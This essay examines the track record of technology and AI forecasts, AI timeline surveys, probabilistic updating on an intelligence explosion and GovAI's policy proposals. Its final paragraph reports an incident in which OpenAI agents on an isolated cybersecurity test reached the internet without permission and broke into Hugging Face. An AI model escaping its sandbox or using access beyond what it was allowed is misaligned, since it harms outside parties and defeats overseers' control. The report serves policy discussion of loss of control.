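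Fermi often appears on lists of such mistakes. By the physicist Leo Szilard's account, Fermi said in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility", and when asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. That estimate didn't rule out a chain reaction, and about one in ten events given that chance should happen. Rutherford's remark is also more defensible than it seems, because he was talking about firing particles at atoms, and nobody knew about fission until 1938.

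Predictions that something would happen soon have also failed. The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed the forecasts of many well-known futurists, cites the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Ehrlich later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Alvin Toffler expected people to colonise the ocean long before 2000. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil wrote that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, and by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029.

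Neither kind of list shows how often experts are wrong, because people compile them from mistakes. If experts called 1,000 ideas hopeless and were right about 980, the other 20 could still fill a book. A reader of *Overconfident Pessimism* asked how anyone could call scientists overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true, and the author withdrew the charge against the scientists he had talked to. Another reader offered the first Moon landing as a counterexample to Yudkowsky's point about flight and atomic energy. In 1964 a landing looked a few years off, and it happened five years later.

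To measure a hit rate, someone has to choose the forecasters without knowing how well they did, and then score everything they predicted.

### Two attempts to score the futurists

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried this with Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose only because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this century the most important in history, and he wanted to answer the objection that nobody can see that far ahead.

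At his request, the consultancy Arb Research gathered 475 files of the three writers' non-fiction, about a third of the total, and pulled out the predictions about technology. It marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous (which included near misses), and rated how far it departed from what people expected at the time. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead, and its percentages exclude the ambiguous ones.

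| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right | Share right, difficult ones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein wrongly expected cures for cancer, the common cold and tooth decay, and some of his correct predictions were easy ones, such as that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky called the overall record of Asimov, Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke "mediocre" but not hopeless.

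He found a similar hit rate for *The Year 2000*, a book of professional futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A 2002 assessment judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed that assessment, thought Kahn and Wiener had written as though they were 90% to 95% sure of their forecasts.

Luu found much lower accuracy. He took his futurists from Wikipedia's list and scored their predictions as written. Kurzweil, whose admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others couldn't be scored because their predictions were too vague or were about dates still too far away.

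For contrast, Luu looked at a few people he remembered as good forecasters, a method he admits could be biased. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions right, though most covered only the next five to ten years. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against people who made wild claims. Caplan's method works very well for winning bets, but nobody using it would have predicted a big change until it was nearly certain.

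Luu concluded that good forecasters knew their subjects deeply and studied their own errors, while the futurists applied one big idea to everything. Kurzweil's idea was accelerating growth. He extended the curve of computing power without asking chip engineers, who already expected trouble. The same criticism applies to anyone who infers an intelligence explosion from a growth curve without checking what sustains the growth.

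### Why the scorers disagree

Karnofsky and Luu mostly scored different people, but their methods would also have produced different scores for the same people. Karnofsky leaves near misses out of his percentages, while Luu counts them as misses. Counting every ambiguous prediction as wrong would lower Asimov's score from 44% to 35% and Clarke's from 47% to 40%. Luu also doesn't score statements that something "may well" happen, because nothing could prove them false, though Arb had marked some of them as right.

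A forecaster's measured accuracy also depends on how the marks are combined. Volunteers had marked 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to Luu, leaves out the volunteers who skipped many questions and counts the true predictions in several ways. Three predictions (3%) had an average mark below 1.5, six (6%) had a median mark of 1, and 14 (13%) had 1 as their most common mark. Karnofsky also gives credit for "weakly true", which brings the share to about a quarter.

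People disagreed about how to score even single predictions. In the comments on Karnofsky's article, a reader defended Heinlein's 1949 claim that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Arb's data collector had marked it wrong because Heinlein was describing old people who retire to the Moon. The reader had more success disputing Arb's decision to mark as right a prediction that an "electronic brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb agreed to change that mark to ambiguous.

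These scores don't show whether the futurists were overconfident, because hardly any of them gave probabilities. If Kurzweil had given each of his predictions a 7% chance, Luu's score would suggest he was well calibrated. But he wrote as if he were nearly certain, which is a better reason to distrust him than the low score alone.

### How little long-range evidence there is

Most of the predictions Arb collected had no date, so Arb usually assumed the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 18 of the predictions that Arb could mark right or wrong were difficult, were about what technology could do, and had a definite date. Asimov got 5 out of 6 right, Clarke 6 out of 11, and Heinlein 0 out of 1. That is 61% overall, but with so few predictions the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The predictions also come from only three people, who shared many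 interests.

Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, earned that record on short-range questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made them famous, found that the accuracy of experts' predictions about politics and economics fell towards chance about five years out. Luu suspects that technology is easier to forecast, because many of the questions are only about whether a trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI now probably forecasts about as well as the best people on the institute's test, but AI has no long-range record either, because its forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet.

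### Early forecasts about AI

Early forecasts by AI researchers were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty for a computer to beat the champion in a match. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year, Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, which was also wrong.

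Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Most of the predicted dates hadn't passed, so they couldn't check those forecasts and looked for patterns instead. The predicted dates tended to cluster 15 to 25 years after the forecasts were made, and experts' dates were similar to everyone else's. We would expect these patterns if people were choosing dates that felt comfortably far away, without calculating anything.

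They also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that many engineers do in small steps, such as shrinking computer chips, and its pace averages out to be fairly predictable. Insight means having an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve such a problem.

### What forecasters expected from AI after 2022

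Later forecasters gave probabilities, which show how likely they thought each outcome was. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity and many shorter-range developments. By 2025 it knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities the forecasters gave to four AI results that later occurred.

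| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse. But the four results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones, because the same improvement in language models lay behind them all. Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, though, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 600,000, but the actual figure was about 10,000.

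Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. FRI also found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views about long-term risks. A good short-range record therefore helps little in deciding whom to believe about an intelligence explosion.

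People who followed AI closely did better. Epoch AI analysed forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025, made by 421 people mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a test of machine-learning research. Their forecast of 62% on a set of cybersecurity problems was too low, as AI reached 82%, while their forecast of 88% on a widely used programming test was too high, as the result was 81%.

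The forecasters' worst mistake was to predict combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, had argued in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. That August he joined FRI's new Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but his forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the newsletter readers' earlier forecast for the end of 2025.

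Todd found the same pattern elsewhere. He had expected AI to score 23% on a hard programming test by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but it scored 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. He thought the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, because things they said would happen in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

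He graded his own forecasts and chose which comparisons to show, but he is specific about his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he had set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread test scores. Scores on these tests usually follow a curve on which going from 10% to 20% is about as big a step as going from 2% to 4%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

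### The mathematics that was due in 2054

The largest miss was in mathematics. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences predicted in December 2024 when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium Problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem whose solution nobody could schedule, followed in November.

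A median of 2054 leaves a 50% chance that the event happens earlier, so an early date doesn't by itself prove the researchers wrong. But if they thought the chance was the same every year, a median wait of about 30 years would give only a 4% chance of a solution within the first 21 months. Events with a 4% chance do happen occasionally, but this one came on top of the other surprises about mathematics.

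The FRI panel's forecast was closer, though the panel didn't expect a breakthrough so soon. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so carelessness probably doesn't explain their caution. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted a breakthrough of this kind, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

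### Grading "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. It includes enough dated numbers to check, and the group has been checking them.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, something the scenario puts a year away takes about 18 months. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

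This grade, too, depends on the averaging method, since the 65% is an average across categories of prediction. If every prediction counts equally, the average for 2025 is 75% and the median 84%, mainly because nearly half the predictions were about computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Scores on the programming test that the newsletter readers overestimated were behind it, reaching 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%. The authors had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research when the story began, which matters most for an explosion. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies' work into one national effort by mid-2026, which it doesn't appear to have done.

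Kokotajlo had made an earlier forecast in 2021, covering the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a blogger who worked on the scenario, says it reads like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". That was an impressive result, but people still talk about the forecast because it came true. Lists of famous forecasting mistakes have the same selection bias, but here it favours the forecaster.

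### How the dates for AGI have moved

Researchers have asked AI specialists several times when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do essentially all human tasks better than people. The exact definitions varied.

| Asked in | Who | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | 2058 | 42 |
| 2019 | AI researchers | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |
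| 2026 | FRI's expert panel | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

Until 2022, AI forecasts looked much like fusion forecasts, with a predicted date that stayed about forty years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the 2019 survey, also includes new answers from some of the people surveyed in 2016. As a group, they had moved their date from 2062 to 2076, a delay of 14 years in only three years. Then ChatGPT appeared, and between the 2022 and 2023 surveys the predicted date moved 13 years earlier.

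In the fusion forecasts that Takeda and colleagues collected, the expected date moved later for two decades and then stopped moving, though those figures were weak. Fusion and AI differ more clearly in their intermediate milestones. ITER and the National Ignition Facility reached theirs years late or haven't reached them yet, while AI has lately been passing its milestones years early. A forecaster should treat those two records differently, even if both fields still put the final goal about 25 years away.

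The forecast dates depend on how the question is worded and how the answers are analysed. In 2023 the same researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the point when every occupation could be fully automated, although the two questions sound nearly equivalent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that each respondent supplies only three points on a curve. Analysts must choose how to join those points and how to combine the curves, and their choices affect the result. Changes over time in the answer to one question are therefore more informative than the date from any single year.

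The 2026 figure comes from FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May. Here AGI means a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

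Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, not in 2050. The question was also about whether most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which they might do only long after it arrives, or never. FRI had already revised *Introducing LEAP* because of a similar wording, after readers pointed out that the institute had treated predictions about which scenario panellists would choose as probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

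FRI had no earlier answers to compare with the AGI date, but in 2025 it had asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If people expect such estimates, including their own, to keep rising, they would have reason to raise their own now, because a forecast should already include the changes the forecaster expects to make.

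### Modelled dates

The AI Futures Project gets much earlier dates from a model. The model's first milestone is an "Automated Coder", AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of the model takes the multiple by which AI speeds up the company's programmers, subtracts 1, and assumes that the result grows exponentially.

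In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a required speed-up of 20. The part of the speed-up above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4¼ doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. This date depends heavily on quantities that nobody has measured well. If each doubling takes 10 months, the date moves to early 2030. If doublings take 5 months but the present speed-up is only 1.2, near the top of what a METR experiment found, the date moves to about spring 2029.

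The group also extrapolated from company revenue and from the length of the tasks AI can complete, and got similar dates. It found the agreement somewhat encouraging, but the same people chose the inputs for every method, and they concede that they may have been subconsciously biased. One of the three forecasters lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, to allow for things the model leaves out. All these dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

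An AI that can replace programmers doesn't have to be as capable as AGI as FRI defines it, which explains some of the twenty-year difference from the panel. Most of the rest comes from disagreement about how strong the feedback loop will be. In early 2026 Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about a year after full coding automation, and his colleague Eli Lifland expected it after about two, because AI would be doing the research. Someone who expects a weak loop could accept the 2028 date for replacing programmers and still put AGI decades later. The model's early AGI dates therefore aren't independent evidence for an intelligence explosion, since they depend partly on assuming one.

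### Why beating the forecasts doesn't establish an explosion

A test score above the forecast shows that AI improved faster than people expected, but not why. As with the speed-up at Anthropic, the cause could be a one-off improvement, and none of the forecasts about mathematics or programming tests measured how much AI itself had contributed to the progress.

Tests also leave out much of what makes research hard. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench, the machine-learning test in its survey, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, such as making a piece of code run faster. A real AI project, by contrast, can have millions of lines of code.

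Forecasters overestimated some effects outside the tests. The newsletter readers predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Most forecasters, including Todd, had expected little effect on total output or employment by now, and he says they were right. Revenue is the main exception, since it shows that customers find AI useful well beyond the tests.

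Epoch AI also compared people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups' forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate, with the group that expected it later very slightly ahead. People can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what those scores will lead to. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, are an example. Lifland expected AGI in about 2031 at the time of the comparison, and Erdil has argued that it is decades away.

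In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, FRI tried to ask more directly about the disputed point, whether AI-driven improvements in AI would lead to an explosion of capabilities. It also asked about research, hiring and the building of data centres. "AI 2027" sets its explosion in 2027, so nobody can grade that part of the scenario yet.

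## From "cannot be ruled out" to a dated probability and a decision

Governments and companies have to make plans before anyone can check whether a forecast of an intelligence explosion was right. It is more useful to give them a probability for each period, and some probability for "never", than to say that an explosion can't be ruled out, which gives them nothing to plan with, or that it will happen in 2028, which is probably wrong.

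### A spread of dates

One way to do this is to write down a few accounts of how the world might work and assign a probability to each. The numbers here are only illustrative.

| Account | Starting weight | Chance each year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow | 40% | 2% | 18% |
| Fast | 30% | 15% | 80% |

The yearly chances are hazard rates, so the slow account gives a 0.98¹⁰ chance, or 82%, of ten years without an explosion. The overall chance of an explosion within ten years is

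0.40 × 0.18 + 0.30 × 0.80 ≈ 31%

The same mixture gives a probability of 5% within one year, 42% within 20 years and 55% within 50. The probability reaches 50% after about 35 years. Someone who had to name a single date might therefore say 2061, but that date alone would not show the nearly one-in-three chance by 2036.

Davidson built his overall forecast for AGI by combining three methods, which counted calendar years, researchers' working years and computing power. He chose the weights by intuition, giving 30% to each method and the other 10% to AGI being impossible. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. More sceptical inputs gave 1%, and more optimistic ones gave 18%.

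### What a new observation does

Suppose researchers observe something four times as likely under the fast account as under either of the others. The fast account's weight rises from 0.30 to 1.20, bringing the total of the three weights to 1.90. Dividing each weight by that total gives 63% for fast, 21% for slow and 16% for never. The chance of an explosion within ten years rises from 31% to about 55% (53% if the 2% and 15% are continuous rates instead of yearly chances). The date at which the forecast reaches 50% changes more, from 35 years away to a little over 8.

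The observation could be two consecutive doublings of AI's efficiency, each clearly faster than the one before, while AI does nearly all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the chance of seeing this in the next few years is 60% under the fast account and 15% under the others, the ratio is four. Not seeing it would lower the ten-year figure from 31% to 22%.

The evidence so far is weaker than that. If the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is 1.5 times as likely under the fast account, as in the earlier example, it raises the 31% only to 38%. High test scores, rising revenue and a faster pace inside one company also partly reflect the same improvements in the models, so multiplying by four for each would count some of the same evidence more than once.

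People may not agree on the ratio. CSET warns that new data may not settle the dispute, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who expects a chip shortage to stop the loop after a few quick doublings would see those doublings as only weak evidence for the fast account.

The starting weights matter at least as much. In the next table, three people see the same observation and agree that it is four times as likely under the fast account.

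| | Never / slow / fast | Ten-year chance before | Ten-year chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 60 / 35 / 5 | 10% | 20% |
| Example above | 30 / 40 / 30 | 31% | 55% |
| Believer | 10 / 20 / 70 | 60% | 74% |

All three have updated correctly but still disagree. The weights must come from growth models and track records, and neither is precise. In the growth models, a certain ratio must exceed 1 for the loop to accelerate. GovAI cites estimates of this ratio from three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. As for track records, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year (Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). AI solved one in September. That is a reason to be wary of very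 low weights on fast progress, even if the forecasters are excellent on other subjects.

The forecast also changes if no explosion occurs. After ten years without one, the weight on "never" would be 44%, the weight on "fast" would be 9%, and the chance of an explosion in the following ten years would be 16%. Unlike fusion forecasters who kept saying "twenty years", anyone who adopts this forecast in 2026 commits to roughly halving the ten-year chance by 2036 if there is no explosion and no other evidence.

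### Five checks on a long-range claim

Most claims about the distant future come without weights or hazard rates, but a reader can still ask:

1. Has anyone defined the event?
2. Is there a date?
3. What would count against the claim?
4. Have its dates receded?
5. Does progress show up in measured quantities?

"An intelligence explosion is coming" fails the first two. Even GovAI concedes that a precise test is tricky and still needs work. People could score a claim such as "By the end of 2036, AI will improve as much in some six-month period as it did from 2023 to 2026, on an index chosen beforehand." But choosing the index is hard. GovAI's researchers say it is unclear how a single measure should weigh AI that does the same work more cheaply against AI that can do new things. It also helps to check whether the definition has changed, as it did when Helion dropped the word "net" from its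 promise of net electricity.

A claim can have a clear date and still be hard to test. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally. By the end of 2027 everyone will know whether it did. But his estimate also implies an 80% chance that it won't, so a quiet year would count only slightly against him. Checking whether someone's modest probabilities are accurate takes many forecasts. Doubters' claims must be testable too, and the joke that fusion is always thirty years away is hard to test because it is consistent with any amount of progress short of a working power plant.

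Fusion does badly on the fourth check, while AI dates have lately moved closer. According to Wennerberg, the AI Futures Project said in November that it expected AI to match the research ability of a leading AI company's staff in 2027. This shift reflects better on the technology than on the forecasters, because forecasts that have to be moved closer were wrong too.

The fifth check depends on choosing the right quantity. Fusion's triple product improved enormously while fusion supplied no electricity. In AI, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarises, found that progress had accelerated but that each further step cost more than the last. Both trends have been measured, and someone who cites only one can make an explosion look either close or out of reach.

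### When a probability is large enough to act on

An unlikely event can be worth preparing for. The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do, and a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected loss it removes. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100 when the physicist Richard Feynman asked them.

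An intelligence explosion isn't itself a loss. GovAI says it could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, as well as pandemics, cyberattacks or a loss of control over AI. So the calculation needs two more numbers: the chance that an explosion leads to disaster, and how much of that chance a precaution removes. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that an explosion has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and that some precaution would prevent one in ten such disasters. With the 31% from the worked example, the precaution is worth

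0.31 × 0.05 × 0.10 × $100 trillion ≈ $155 billion

The precaution is worth $50 billion to the doubter in the table, who starts at 10%, and about $300 billion to the believer. All three people in the table should buy it if it costs $100 million, but the doubter should refuse if it costs $100 billion. People can therefore disagree a great deal about an intelligence explosion and still agree about cheap precautions.

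The best-known objection to this kind of reasoning is that a large enough imagined loss can justify anything. In *Pascal's mugging*, a short dialogue by Bostrom (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. The mugger promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance of that at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days in exchange for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier.

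*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the objection harder to avoid by removing the magic from the mugger's story. The mugger asks for a pint of beer and appeals instead to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future, which even trivial actions have some infinitesimal chance of affecting.

The usual reply is that the probabilities people give for AI disasters aren't tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety gave probabilities such as 10%, 20% or 50% for human extinction within a decade, and points out that people deal with 10% probabilities all the time. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2023) gives examples of much smaller probabilities that people still act on. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet pilots rehearse and plan for it before each take-off. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to destroy civilisation,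 although the chance of an impact is roughly one in a million per century or less. The essay suggests that worries about Pascal's mugging shouldn't apply to risks above about one in a million.

That threshold depends on how people divide up a risk. Crossing one road without looking might carry only an eight-in-a-million chance of injury, but the risk adds up for someone who does it every day for life. More importantly, a high chance of disaster doesn't by itself justify paying the mugger. Even if he offered to prevent a disaster that was 50% likely, handing over the wallet almost certainly wouldn't help. The relevant number is how much an action changes the probability of disaster. A government that can inspect a few AI companies could plausibly reduce the risk, though it could also increase it.

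The source of the probabilities is a separate worry. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks the habit of making up a number for the chance of doom, and cites the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. That figure is too large for a Pascal's mugging, but this doesn't make it reliable, and people who work in AI safety presumably chose the job partly because they think the risk is high. Price answers that risk managers usually have to work with rough, disputed probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice. When nobody can pin down a probability, it is sensible to check whether the decision changes across the plausible range, as it did for the $100 billion precaution but not for the cheap one.

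### GovAI's proposals

When a probability is this uncertain, a step that costs little and produces information is usually better than one that costs a lot and can't be undone. Information is worth paying for if it could change a decision. Suppose a government would accept an expensive restriction only if the ten-year chance of an explosion were above 50%. At 31% it should hold off, but it should pay to find out whether doublings are getting shorter, because evidence that they are could raise the estimate to 55%.

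Reporting rules are the clearest case. GovAI wants governments to consider requiring the leading companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast its efficiency improves, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI workers. Companies would also report incidents and explain how they oversee AI in important research decisions. Outside auditors could work inside the companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. These rules would take some of the companies' time and make them disclose some information they now keep secret, but governments could repeal the rules if they proved useless.

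Emergency plans also cost little money. GovAI suggests writing them for mass unemployment, international instability and loss of control over AI, and running war games to test how governments would respond.

Safety conditions would be more burdensome. A company might have to monitor its automated research properly before continuing it, or run risky systems on networks with no outside connection. The strongest proposal is a cap on how much AI may improve in a given period, which GovAI's summary calls "a speed limit on capabilities growth". Ord lists monthly caps as one possible restriction, along with enforced pauses at set capability levels and bans on some forms of self-improvement.

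A speed limit needs an agreed measure of speed, which nobody has yet, and a way to check that foreign competitors are obeying it too. It would delay benefits as well as dangers, and some people could die waiting for a cure. GovAI also warns that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except the one it favours.

Those are good reasons not to impose a speed limit based on today's evidence, but waiting for clear evidence is also risky. In GovAI's illustration, AI does all the research, nothing else slows it down, and each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last, starting at 4.5 months. Progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. A government that waited to see three doublings, each shorter than the one before, would have waited ten and a half months, and few legislatures could write and pass a law on AI in the remaining six and a half or so.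 GovAI therefore recommends making preparations in advance and activating them as evidence comes in. For a speed limit, that would mean agreeing on the measure, the inspections and the trigger now, and imposing the limit only if the trigger is met.

### The case that this is a distraction

Critics reply that preparing for unproved scenarios takes money and attention away from problems that already exist. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) object that nobody has a roadmap to AGI and that GovAI never specifies how AI research would have to progress to produce an explosion. A bottleneck in data, hardware or model design could stop it, as could one nobody has thought of. They call the expectation of imminent AGI "pure speculation" and conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of doom should be "vanishingly slim". They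 also write that the race to build AGI is increasing demand for energy, mostly from fossil fuels, when the world needs to cut emissions by 18% before 2030 to have even a slim chance of avoiding climate catastrophe.

Their point about bottlenecks is a reason to put more weight on "slow" and "never". It doesn't justify calling the chance of an explosion "vanishingly slim", just as a missing proof doesn't make one impossible. Their argument about energy is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the probability of an explosion. But it counts against the companies' race, which GovAI's proposals would restrain, so someone could support a speed limit for that reason alone.

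Others distrust the motives behind the warnings. The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, calls apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products seem more powerful and plays down their ordinary harms. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes claims about AGI's transformative effects as central to the companies' sales pitch to investors. Wennerberg thinks the safety researchers are sincere. A claim can be true even if a company profits from it, so the sales pitch is a reason to check the companies' figures independently, which is the purpose of the reporting rules.

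Researchers can test whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Reading about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, but it didn't consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In one experiment, people who had read the catastrophe items rated the impact of present harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger experiment that followed found no such effect.

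That is good evidence about what members of the public think just after reading a few headlines. But we can infer little from it about research budgets or about legislators who have time for only one AI bill, which is where a distraction would do the most damage.

The two agendas overlap more than the argument suggests. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. GovAI treats the incident as an early warning about losing control. Hattiangadi and colleagues reject the idea that the agents "went rogue" and blame OpenAI, which had removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with too little supervision. On either account, a rule requiring proper isolation and monitoring would address a harm that has already happened.
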